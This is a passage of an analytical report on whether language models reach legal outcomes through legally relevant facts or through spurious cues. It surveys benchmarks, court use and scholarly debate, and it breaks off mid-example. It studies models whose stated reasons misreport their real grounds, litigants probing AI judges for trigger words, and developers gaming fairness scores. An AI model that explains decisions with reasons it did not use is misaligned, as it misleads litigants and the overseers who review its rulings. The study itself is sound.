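# Measuring whether language models decide legal questions on legally relevant evidence

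## Legal tasks, outcomes and the grounds behind them

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Lawyers, researchers and some judges now ask these models legal questions, and many of the answers are right. A model may reach a right answer by applying the law to the facts of the case, or by using a word in the file that happened to go with that answer in earlier cases. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model in a new case, and counting right answers is a poor way to detect it.

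### Legal tasks for language models

In legal judgment prediction, the model reads a description of a case and predicts what the court decided, such as whether a state violated article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and degrading treatment, or how many months a defendant must serve. In other tasks, the model identifies which statute governs a set of facts, or applies a given rule to the facts to reach a result. In contract review, the model reports whether an agreement contains a given clause, or what that clause allows. Legal research is more open-ended, since the model searches for statutes and precedents and writes an answer based on them.

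Some legal questions depend on the meaning of a single term. In *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) describe two American appeals in which Judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models. The first concerned whether "landscaping" in an insurance contract covered installing an in-ground trampoline, and the second whether robbers who threaten their victims at gunpoint have used "physical restraint", which can lengthen the sentence. Newsom was optimistic about using the models, but Curl and colleagues oppose the practice because a developer's choices shape what a model writes and outsiders can do little to check those choices. Judges on the District of Columbia Court of Appeals also disagreed about the practice in *Ross v. United States*, where the court's opinion rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge and the dissent used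 its output for support.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) collects 162 such tasks, many hand-made by legal professionals, and sorts them into six types of legal reasoning that lawyers would recognise: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying the rule, reaching the conclusion, interpreting legal language and understanding legal argument. The first four follow the scheme American lawyers know as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion).

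Guha and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an invented company that sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its principal place of business, which bears on whether a federal court can hear a suit against it. The rule, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. Applying the rule means relying on the fact that the chief executive and the board work in California, and disregarding the sales in Texas and the factory in Florida. The conclusion is that the company's principal place of business is in California.

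LegalBench grades the last two steps separately. For the conclusion, only the answer counts, so a model that always named California would get this question right. For the application, the model must also explain how the rule fits the facts, and the graders check whether the explanation is free of errors and whether it contains any analysis. Guha and colleagues included only tasks with answers they treat as objectively correct and left out cases on which reasonable lawyers would differ.

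### Use in courts and law firms

Courts mostly use AI for supporting tasks rather than to decide cases. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public list of software for courts and the wider justice system. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Of those 51, 33 offer decision support, which includes summarising texts, extracting information from applications and calculating scales for sentencing or compensation. Only two predict the outcome of litigation. One of these, a Bulgarian tool trained on anonymised court decisions that judges had selected, also drafts judicial acts. CEPEJ had received no reports of decision processes running without any human supervision.

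American figures show the same pattern. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Two judges said they used AI to "make decisions" and five to "inform decisions". These percentages are rough because fewer than a quarter of the sample responded and judges were free to ignore a survey on a delicate subject.

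Chinese courts have gone further, with national and local programmes that use software to find similar cases and generate draft judgments (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court built a system based on language models in 2024. Zheng (2026) reported that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more cities are to adopt the system. The caseload figure comes from the court itself and measures speed, not the quality of the judgments.

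Lawyers seem to be ahead of judges in using AI. A LexisNexis survey of 404 legal professionals in mainland China found that 88% used AI tools, commonly to draft memos and contracts and to summarise case files, according to Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025). LexisNexis sells legal research software, so it has an interest in the result. Courts in the United States also lag behind attorneys, although federal judges are trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

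Several judiciaries allow AI to assist judges but not to decide cases. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) accepts AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the pilots behind it included summarisation, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. Quebec's courts have stricter guidelines, quoted in Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, that forbid any use that would determine the outcome, interpret the relevance of facts or formulate the reasons for a decision.

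The line is harder to apply in practice than in theory, because a tool that only summarises a file still affects which facts reach the judge. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, saw a similar difficulty in documents that lawyers and witnesses prepare. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, the council's final report distinguishes AI that generates content from AI that influences it, for instance by affecting what the writer selects.

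### From a case text to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens of the case text and the question into numbers and passes them through a large network of arithmetic operations, which computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the question calls for "yes" or "no", the simplest procedure is to take whichever has the higher probability. For a longer answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training determines the network's settings. As Curl and colleagues explain, pre-training adjusts the network to predict the next token across billions of examples. A model with no other training may respond to "What is landscaping?" with "What is hiking?", because its data includes lists of questions. Post-training on further examples teaches it to follow instructions and give answers.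 Nothing in this procedure separates legally relevant facts from the rest of the text. The filing date of a claim and the letterhead above it both enter the calculation, and how much each affects the answer depends on what the network learned in training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. One recent example is Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Practising lawyers wrote the questions, the reference answers and, for each question, a list of 1 to 31 points that a correct response must contain. The models search case law and the web before they answer, and another language model checks each response against the list. In August 2026 the best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, earned 90.58% of the available points but covered every point on only 55.29% of the questions. Both figures come from the same responses, so the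 scoring rule makes a large difference. Neither figure shows which parts of the material led the model to its answers, because both measure only the text it produced.

### Outcome, stated reasons and grounds

This report distinguishes three things that are easily confused. The *outcome* is the answer a model gives to a legal question, such as "liable", "article 3 violated" or "36 months". The *grounds* are the features of the input that produced the outcome. The *stated reasons* are the explanation the model writes, which may not report its grounds. LegalBench's conclusion tasks test outcomes and its application tasks test stated reasons, but neither measures grounds directly.

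The outcome of a case and the reasons stated for it can come from different sources. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) studies a Shenzhen court that uses a model to write judicial opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. The reasoning may be legally sound, but it cannot show how the model reached the outcome, because the judge had already supplied it. Liu and Li suspect that this procedure reinforces the judge's initial belief and so amplifies errors, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. When a single model supplies both the outcome and the reasons, the stated reasons may still differ from how the model reached the outcome, though the difference is harder to detect.

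Grounds may be good or bad in law. A *legally relevant fact* is a fact that the applicable law allows to affect the outcome of the question. A *spurious cue* is a feature that correlates with an outcome in the data but has no legal weight. Relevance depends on the question. The factory in Florida has no bearing on the company's principal place of business, but it could matter a great deal in a dispute over an injury on the factory floor.

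A model can score well by relying on a spurious cue, as an invented example shows. A benefits office has 1,000 old claims. Claimants filed 500 of them after the deadline, and the law requires the office to refuse those and grant the rest. The office used to send a reminder letter to people whose claims had not yet arrived, so the word "reminder" appears in 450 of the late files. It also appears in 50 of the timely ones, perhaps because the letter and the claim crossed in the post. Suppose a model looks only for this word, refusing every claim whose file contains it and granting the rest.

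| Files | Number | Lawful outcome | Model's outcome | Model correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late, with "reminder" | 450 | Refuse | Refuse | 450 |
| Late, without "reminder" | 50 | Refuse | Grant | 0 |
| Timely, with "reminder" | 50 | Grant | Refuse | 0 |
| Timely, without "reminder" | 450 | Grant | Grant | 450 |

The model gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right, or 90%. A clerk who reads the filing dates but misreads one in ten also scores 90%.

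Then the office changes its letters, and the word now occurs equally often in both groups, for example in 300 of the 500 late files and 300 of the 500 timely ones in a new batch. The model correctly refuses 300 late claims and correctly grants 200 timely ones, so it gets 500 out of 1,000 right, or 50%, which is no better than chance. If the word occurs in *k* files of each group, the model gets *k* + (500 − *k*) = 500 right, whatever *k* is. The clerk still scores about 90%, because the wording of the letters affects neither the deadline nor the dates on the claims.

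The clerk and the model had the same accuracy on the old files, so accuracy could not have revealed the difference between them, even with more files of the same pattern. They do get different files wrong. The model fails on all 100 old files in which the word and the deadline indicate opposite outcomes, whereas the clerk fails on about ten of those if the misreadings are spread evenly. But someone has to suspect the word "reminder" before they will think to check those 100 files.

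Asking the model for an explanation would not necessarily have helped either. Suppose it attaches the sentence "The claim arrived after the deadline" to each refusal. On the old files it refuses 500 claims, and for 450 of them the sentence is true and a lawyer would accept it as a sufficient reason. But the sentence misstates the model's grounds in all 500 cases, because the filing date played no part in any refusal.

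This raises the questions of how to identify a model's grounds when neither its score nor its explanation establishes them, and what determines which grounds are right. In the benefits office example, the statute makes the deadline relevant and the letter irrelevant. But many other legal rules depend on words like "reasonable", and lawyers disagree about which facts should count under those rules.

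## Arguments for and against judging the grounds as well as the outcome

Finding out what a model relied on takes far more work than counting its right answers. Courts have never known exactly why a human judge decides a case a certain way, and some legal scholars would accept the same uncertainty about models. Others think that a right outcome reached on a wrong ground gives a court little reason to trust the model's next outcome, and that it can still be unfair to the litigant. The two groups disagree partly about law and partly because they have different tasks in mind.

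### When the cue shifts

The simplest argument for examining grounds is that a court cannot tell from a model's score on past cases how the model will do on new ones unless the court also knows what the model relies on. A test score measures accuracy on cases like those in the test. A spurious cue correlates with an outcome because of some circumstance outside the law, such as an office's habit of posting reminders, and that circumstance can change while the law stays the same. In the benefits office, the old score did not indicate what would happen when the letters changed.

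A critic can answer that the office should have kept measuring the model's accuracy. If a clerk rechecks a sample of claims every month, the office will soon notice a fall in accuracy and can switch the model off without first explaining the fall. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, opposes using current language models to interpret law, but it recommends a similar approach for routine tasks with verifiable results, which is to test the system against a benchmark beforehand and keep monitoring it afterwards.

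This works for deadlines because the clerk can look up the right answer. It works less well where the parties dispute the right answer, since each item in the sample then needs its own judgment. Monitoring also finds the fault only after it has done some harm. With the new letters, the model refuses 300 timely claims in every 1,000.

### Equal treatment and the chance to reply

Courts have a duty to treat like cases alike, and two cases are alike for this purpose when they share every legally relevant fact. A model that relies on a spurious cue breaks this principle even if it is highly accurate, because it can give two such cases different outcomes when the cue appears in only one of them.

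When a rule fixes the outcome, this argument gives little reason to do more than count errors. If two identical claims get different answers, at least one is wrong, and a large enough test will detect such errors. The argument matters much more when the law allows a range of outcomes. Suppose a judge may impose anything from 30 to 40 months for an offence, and a model recommends 32 months for defendants with one kind of surname and 38 for the rest. All of these sentences are within the permitted range, so checking the outcomes would find no error, and the fault can be found only by examining why the recommendations differ.

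Defenders of machine judging reply that human judges are not very consistent either, and that one model deciding every case might do better than thousands of judges. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country where human legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored model called Judge.AI applies them. He argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, must welcome this arrangement. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that he assumes Judge.AI is perfectly neutral and accurate, so his argument establishes nothing about real models. They add that predictability alone is not a good reason to use a method, because one that always favoured the party with the longer name would be cheap and entirely predictable.

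The grounds also matter to the losing party, who cannot rebut a consideration without knowing that it played a part. If the stated reasons differ from the grounds, the party will contest a point that made no difference. Suppose the benefits office tells a claimant that her claim arrived after the deadline, and she produces a receipt that proves otherwise. If the office adds the receipt to the file and runs the model again, the model refuses the claim again because the word "reminder" is still in the file.

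An appeal to a human official can correct a model's bad decision, provided the official checks the evidence, such as a receipt. If the written reasons fail, the official can reverse the decision without knowing what produced it. This safeguard fails if the same model also decides the appeal, or if the official gets into the habit of agreeing with the model.

### Drafting for the machine

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), which defends AI judges, also gives the clearest account of how litigants could exploit them. An AI judge may learn to rely on particular words in the briefs that happened to go with success in past cases, and litigants who discover those words can put them in their own briefs. If the public can run the program, a well-funded party can try thousands of versions of the same facts and file whichever does best. Accuracy on past cases does not protect against this, because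 the people who wrote those briefs did not know an AI judge would rely on those words.

Volokh replies that human judges have weaknesses too. Lawyers already dwell on a client's moving but irrelevant injuries, and some clients hire an advocate because the judge likes him. But he concedes that one program may decide a large share of all cases, so a single trick can work many times. He also concedes that people know roughly what mistakes human judges make, whereas a program's ruling could conceivably depend on a set of magic words. Publishing the program helps advocacy groups test for bias, but it also helps litigants look for glitches. Volokh does not think these problems rule out AI judges, but he accepts such judges only if someone can protect them adequately against hacking and similar attacks.

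### Legal duties to give reasons

Another argument for judging the grounds is that, under existing law, some decisions are lawful only if the decision-maker gives reasons. This duty exists so that people can understand and challenge the decision, and reasons unconnected with the real grounds don't help them do that. On this view, a court that relies on a model must know the model's grounds.

In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a fair trial obliges courts to give reasons for their judgments, though not a detailed answer to every argument. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes a system as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a set of facts. Its recitals exclude purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, and add that final decisions must remain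 human-driven. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a listed high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on the system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The main duties for high-risk systems of this kind do not apply until 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but covers only systems on the same high-risk list, so its practical use before December 2027 is uncertain.

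The second step is weaker. A court could arguably satisfy Article 86 by explaining that a model summarised the file and that the judge then found the claim to be late. The wording does not expressly require the court to explain which parts of the file affected the summary. The law therefore firmly supports stating reasons but only indirectly supports an inquiry into grounds.

### Persuasion as the test

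Volokh would judge a machine by its output and ignore its method. He argues that if a program diagnoses illness reliably, patients should use it whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. A bare result is not enough in law, so an AI judge would have to write opinions. To evaluate them, Volokh proposes the Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human contestant's do.

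Volokh prefers persuasiveness to correctness as the test because experts often disagree about what is correct, especially when the law uses a standard such as reasonableness. If an opinion persuades an evaluator, the evaluator has concluded that its result is right. Volokh therefore argues that if the considered judgment of experts is the best available measure of good judging, and a program does as well by that measure as human judges, there is no good reason to reject the program because of how it works internally. He makes an exception for fact-finding, where testers would use cases in which they know who is lying and count how often each contestant, human or program, finds the truth.

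He also describes how such a program could choose a result. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, score each opinion for persuasiveness, and adopt the result whose opinion scored highest. In an invented negligence case, if the opinion for the claimant scores 0.70 and the opinion for the defendant 0.62, the claimant wins.

The procedure depends on *M*(*r*) being the best opinion for each side. Suppose the program was trained on few successful defences of this kind and writes a poor opinion for the defendant, when the best possible one would have scored 0.75. The claimant then wins because of a gap in the training data. The panel might notice this during the contest if a human contestant wrote the better opinion, but a defendant whose case the program later decides alone has no other opinion to compare with the program's. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue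 more generally that a model may argue one side more persuasively for arbitrary reasons, so its better argument is no evidence that the side has the better case.

Volokh would supplement the panel's judgment with a test for prejudice. He would give the program pairs of cases with the same facts but different demographic details for a witness, and have its developers correct it if the results differ without a convincing explanation. This test looks only at outputs, but it checks what influenced them. So even Volokh accepts some examination of grounds, and he disagrees with the other camp largely about how many possible cues deserve such a test.

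### Discovery and justification

A distinction in the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom's *The Judicial Decision* (1961) strengthens the case for judging outcomes alone. Wasserstrom separated the process of discovery, by which someone arrives at a conclusion, from the process of justification, by which someone shows that the conclusion is sound. He imagined a scientist who finds a cancer vaccine by writing a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. Experiments can establish whether the vaccine works, regardless of how the scientist found it. Likewise, a judge may arrive at a result by study or by instinct, and the decision is sound if a good legal argument supports it. By the same reasoning, if a model's outcome follows from the law and the facts, it doesn't matter that the model reached it because of the word "reminder".

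Grimmelmann and colleagues respond that adjudication requires a good-faith and minimally rational effort to reach a legal conclusion, as well as a text that reads like one. Few people would accept a judge's decision, even with a faultless opinion, if she later admitted that her pet octopus had picked the winner by eating from a box with that party's name on it. They contrast this with mathematics, where a valid proof is still valid if the mathematician received it in a divine message. The legal system already enforces the requirement in some ways. A conflict of interest taints a judgment however well the judge writes, and disciplinary bodies have sanctioned judges for deciding by coin toss. Juries give no reasons, so their verdicts get their authority almost entirely from the way jurors reach them.

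Whether it is enough to judge the outcome and the argument depends largely on how far the justification determines the result. Experiments can show that a vaccine fails, and a sound proof rules out an equally sound proof of the opposite. A legal opinion often doesn't rule out the opposite result, since a capable lawyer can write a respectable opinion for either side of a close case. Justification then narrows the choice to two results, and the process of discovery picks between them, so the octopus decides who wins. In a case with only one defensible answer, the octopus can do no harm as long as somebody checks the opinion, and Wasserstrom's distinction between discovery and justification supports judging by outcome and argument alone.

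Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judging would be deficient in its rationale even if it reached the same outcomes as human judges. Grimmelmann and colleagues do not make so broad a claim, and they take no position on whether judging requires moral faculties or whether a computer could have them.

### Judges who decide first

The legal realists, American lawyers and scholars active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, doubted that judicial opinions describe how judges decide. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that after studying a case he waited for a hunch, and only then worked to justify it to himself and his critics. Jerome Frank, who later became a federal judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges commonly begin with a conclusion and then look for premises to support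 it. Volokh similarly argues that people in general often cannot say with confidence why they reached a judgment. In his view, an AI judge should offer the most persuasive explanation for its result but need not give a true account of how it got there.

One objection is that a machine should not have to pass a test that people fail, since society accepts human judges' decisions even though their opinions often don't report the grounds for them. Experiments on human judges, described in a later section, lend some support to the claim about their opinions.

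The objection does not distinguish the order in which a judge decides and reasons from the facts that influence the decision. Hutcheson had his hunch after going through the materials, so the legally relevant facts may well have influenced it. A judge can decide first, reason afterwards and still decide on good grounds. Society also does not simply accept whatever influences a judge. Rules on conflicts of interest are meant to keep out bad grounds, panels and appeals reduce their effect, and Frank himself wanted judges to become aware of their own prejudices.

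Volokh also points out that developers can test a program by changing only the defendant's race and asking for a second ruling, provided the program keeps no memory of the first. This test is not reliable on a human judge. The realists' doubts are a reason to set the pass mark by human performance rather than perfection, but they do not justify skipping a test that takes little effort to run.

### The reliability gap and the epistemic gap

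Grimmelmann and colleagues ask what a court would have to know before it used a language model to interpret a legal text. They describe a reliability gap, which concerns whether a method gives stable results when irrelevant details change, and an epistemic gap, which concerns whether the method measures what its users claim. For example, a survey of cereal buyers could be large and perfectly consistent and still be the wrong way to find the surface temperature of the sun.

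Grimmelmann and colleagues tested reliability by repeating other people's experiments. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had asked an OpenAI model about a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The model assigned a probability of 94.72% to the word "second" and 0.68% to "first". When Grimmelmann and colleagues asked a later version of the model the same question, it gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second".

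The wording of the model's own sentence also affected its answer. In "the ... filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second", but in "the date of the ... filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". When offered two options labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose A almost regardless of its content. GPT-4 models depended less on the order, but swapping the names of the two spouses changed their rate of noncommittal answers from about 50% to about 80%.

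The researchers also repeated Judge Newsom's questions about landscaping 1,000 times. With his wording, GPT-3.5 counted the trampoline as landscaping twice as often as it didn't. When they changed the first question to "whats landscaping mean?", it answered no six times as often as yes.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how large such effects are in current ones, but a larger study had similar results. According to Harvard Law School's account of a panel discussion, the economics and law student Carissa Chen put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. Irrelevant context changed the answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected whether it called a tomato a vegetable. Chen suggested that agreement across many models and prompts might still identify easy questions,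 such as whether a car is a vehicle.

Making a model reliable would not ensure that it decides on legally relevant evidence. The model in the benefits office is perfectly reliable, but it measures only whether the file contains the word "reminder". It gives the same file the same answer every time, and rephrasing the file affects the answer only if that word is added or removed.

To show that a method measures legal meaning, researchers need an accepted standard for comparison, and Grimmelmann and colleagues find that advocates of these methods tend not to keep to theirs. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude the briefs in 37 decided Supreme Court cases, and Claude agreed with the Court in 27 (73%). He reported that in the other ten he often found Claude more persuasive than the Court. He may be right, but he is then using his own judgment as the standard instead of the Court's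 decisions. A more careful study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared four ways of questioning ChatGPT with a survey of 2,800 English speakers, and three of the four gave significantly different results from the survey.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, would still object if both gaps closed. They criticize "empirical judging", the idea that data about how people use language can replace a judge's subjective choices. They argue that a judge who consults a model still makes discretionary choices to infer an ordinary meaning, and that applying a legal term always involves a judgment about what ought to follow, which no record of usage contains. They also deny that crowdsourced meaning has democratic legitimacy. In their view, a model that successfully approximated ordinary people's understanding would only make this political problem more obvious.

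A judge like Newsom can reply that dictionaries also leave room for choice, and that he treats the model as one source among several. At the Harvard panel he said he did not want judges to ask ChatGPT for the answer to the question in the case. This reply answers the point about discretion fairly well, because a judge who discloses the queries hides no more than one who picks a dictionary. It answers the other two points less well, but they apply to much more than language models. If they are right, a judge who settled the meaning of a statute by opinion poll would be making the same mistake.

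### Cheap checks and scores that developers can game

If a lawyer can verify an output for less than it would cost to produce, and the check catches the errors that matter, the model's grounds make no difference to the client. Judge Newsom took this view of briefs written by ChatGPT. He would accept them with proper disclosure because his chambers check the citations anyway.

A citation check covers only what the model wrote, so it will expose an invented case but not a real one that the model overlooked. On Legal Research Bench, even the best model gave complete answers to little more than half of the questions, which suggests that omissions are common. To be sure that nothing is missing, a lawyer may have to redo most of the research, which takes much more work than checking citations.

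A final objection is that a model can do well on tests of grounds and still rely on irrelevant details. Developers train and select models to do well on published scores. If a score rewards a model for ignoring names, a developer can train it on pairs of cases with the names swapped until the score is perfect, but the model may still respond to postcodes or spelling. The score would then give courts too much confidence in the model. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe a similar problem with attempts to fix prompts. Limiting a model to one-word answers removes the effect of its own phrasing, but the wording of the question then matters more, and using several prompts can steer the model towards the same irrelevant details.

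Developers can game outcome scores in the same way, so this objection gives no reason to prefer them. It does suggest that testers should keep some of their cues secret and change them often. A good result should also count as evidence only about the cues in the test.

### Which tasks favour which side

The case for judging outcomes alone is strongest where an answer is easy to verify or where nobody defers to it. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite finding choice-of-venue clauses in contracts and detecting procedural defects in court filings, where testers can compare the output with a curated list. They also see little harm in a judge asking a model for the best counterarguments to a draft opinion, since she evaluates the arguments herself, or in a litigant offering model output as evidence, since the other side can attack it in court. Volokh adds arbitration by consent, for which a consumer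 group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results in advance.

Grounds matter most when the law allows several outcomes and the model's choice among them binds someone, most clearly in sentencing within a range. They also matter when an office decides so many claims that nobody rechecks them individually, even if each claim falls under a clear rule. Unikowsky has proposed automating American veterans' benefits claims this way. If the model proved too strict, officials could adjust its instructions until the percentage of successful claims was satisfactory. But a model can reach a satisfactory percentage on a bad ground. In the old files of the benefits office, the model that looked for "reminder" granted exactly the lawful number of claims, 500 of 1,000, but 50 of those grants went to people who had filed late, while 50 people who had filed on time got nothing.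 Unikowsky would allow an appeal to a human judge, which would help those wrongly refused claimants who appealed.

Summaries and chronologies are harder to classify. A judge can read a summary in minutes, but checking it for omissions means reading the whole file, and an omitted fact may be the one that decides the case. Based on CEPEJ's list of tools, these are also among the tasks that courts most readily give to AI.

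## Deciding which facts should count

Testing a model's grounds for a decision requires a *reference standard*, a record of the facts that should count in each test case, to compare with whatever the model relied on. For the benefits office, this standard was a single line because the statute made the filing date decisive. Few legal questions are so easy. Researchers take their standards from passages marked by experts, court opinions, statutes rewritten as formal rules, catalogues of typical facts, and grading rubrics. Lawyers can dispute all of these.

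### Passages that experts mark

The most direct method is to ask lawyers to highlight the facts that matter in a case. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) did this with 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Two specialists in human rights law read the statement of facts and a list of the articles the applicant had invoked. For each article, they predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the text that led them to that prediction. Many applicants had invoked several articles, so the 40 cases produced 76 case-article pairs.

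The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. Let *p*ₒ be the share of words on which the experts agree, either because both marked the word or because neither did. Let *p*ₑ be the share on which they would agree by chance, given how much text each of them marks. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Complete agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The two experts averaged 0.24, and even their best pair reached only 0.56.

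Some of this disagreement came from the instructions rather than the law. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, has many parts, and the experts did not know which part the applicant had invoked. Their agreement averaged 0.15 on article 6 and 0.26 on the other articles, a gap that more precise instructions might close. Xu and colleagues also expected less agreement in cases that had divided the judges, but they found more, 0.34 against 0.22 for unanimous cases. They suggest that the law had settled by the time the experts read the cases. That would have had to happen quickly, since the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the study came out in 2023. The experts also said that they might select the same facts but interpret them differently.

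What the experts know beforehand also affects what they mark. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports a study of ten Strasbourg cases in which the expert knew that the court had found a violation and marked the facts that supported this result. Xu and colleagues had avoided that procedure because an expert who would have decided the other way has to argue against her own view. The procedure also leaves out any fact that helped the state. The study was small because expert time is expensive, and even ten cases cost thousands of euros.

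Training makes annotators more consistent. For *HKJudge* (2026), a collection of Hong Kong judgments, ten graduate students practised labelling until they matched a prepared set of answers more than 80% of the time, and senior experts settled borderline cases. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), one arbiter resolved every disagreement. According to the same paper, many studies of legal texts use a single annotator or do not report agreement. Answer sets and arbiters make labels consistent, but the labels then reflect the opinions of whoever wrote the answers or resolved the disagreements.

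How often annotators agree depends heavily on the question. For *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether a cited authority supported the point for which a lawyer cited it. All three agreed on six of the seven examples (86%) in one hard set. The annotators for *JUDGEBERT* (2025) agreed only 26% of the time on whether a rewording kept a sentence's legal meaning. That low agreement matters for any test that makes edits meant to leave a case's outcome unchanged, because someone has to confirm that the edits changed nothing legally important.

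### The court's own opinion

Published opinions already contain reasons, so researchers can collect a large reference standard without paying anyone to decide the cases again. The judge also has the authority to say which facts count, at least in that case. The legal realists' complaint that opinions hide how judges really decide matters less here than in the debate about human judging, because a reference standard only has to record which facts the law allows to count, whether or not they influenced the judge.

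The statement of facts is a bigger problem. Registrars at the European Court of Human Rights summarise what happened, and Xu and colleagues point out that the summary reflects the registrars' own framing. If the summary omits or barely mentions a fact that helped the losing side, neither an expert nor a model can give that fact proper weight.

Readers also disagree about what an opinion's reasons are. The annotators for *MARRO* (2025) sorted the sentences of Indian and British Supreme Court judgments by function. Their overall agreement was above 0.9, but they disagreed significantly over which sentences stated the *ratio*, the reasoning on which the decision rests.

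French judges often apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts to recognise when this happens. Two experts judged 1,015 pairs of a passage and an article, and agreed on 67% of them (κ = 0.33). In one disputed pair, the court had called a copy of a loan agreement "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361. The first expert thought the court was applying the article. The second replied that consumer loans have their own rules of proof in a different code, and a third expert, who settled disputes, agreed with the second.

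That third expert decided 339 pairs and answered no in 93%. The final standard therefore has 450 pairs marked yes, fewer than either of the first two experts marked (508 and 681). A third expert who answered yes more often would have produced a very different standard from the same opinions. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only pairs that an OpenAI model had already accepted, so ordinary passages would probably cause less disagreement.

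Researchers who process opinions automatically can get even the outcome wrong. Namazov and colleagues found that of the 3,549 training cases an earlier Strasbourg dataset listed as non-violations, only 652 actually were. Most of the others were inadmissible applications, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation.

### Statutes as formal rules

Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated a statute into logic in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). Under the Act, a child born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there at the time of the birth. The program expresses this as a rule with separate conditions and derives the outcome from the facts the user enters. The rule provides a reference standard, because a fact can count only if it bears on one of the conditions. The program can also show when such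 a fact no longer affects the outcome. For example, if the mother is a citizen, it makes no difference whether the father is settled.

This source is the most exact of the five, but it covers only what the translators could formalise. The Act requires good character for naturalisation, but no list of conditions settles who has it, so the program has to ask the user. The translators also have to resolve ambiguities in the Act, and a court may later resolve them differently.

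### HYPO and CATO

In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that argued about American trade secret law by comparing a new case with old ones. HYPO described each case along thirteen dimensions, such as the number of outsiders who had learned the secret. Its successor CATO, by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, used factors instead. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, though other facts can outweigh it. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists CATO's 26 factors, 13 for each side. For example, security measures taken by the owner of the secret favour the owner, while competitors' existing knowledge of the information favours the defendant.

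Bench-Capon explains the method with a simplified case called Bribed. A company sues a rival that bribed one of its employees for a secret. The company had taken security measures, but it had also told outsiders, and people could discover the secret by taking the product apart. The argument has three steps:

1. The company cites the most similar case that its side won. In Deceived, another company had also taken security measures and told outsiders, and it won against a rival that used deception.
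2. The rival answers that it deceived nobody, and that the company's secret was easier to discover from the product. It also cites NoMeasures, in which the defendant won despite having bribed an employee.
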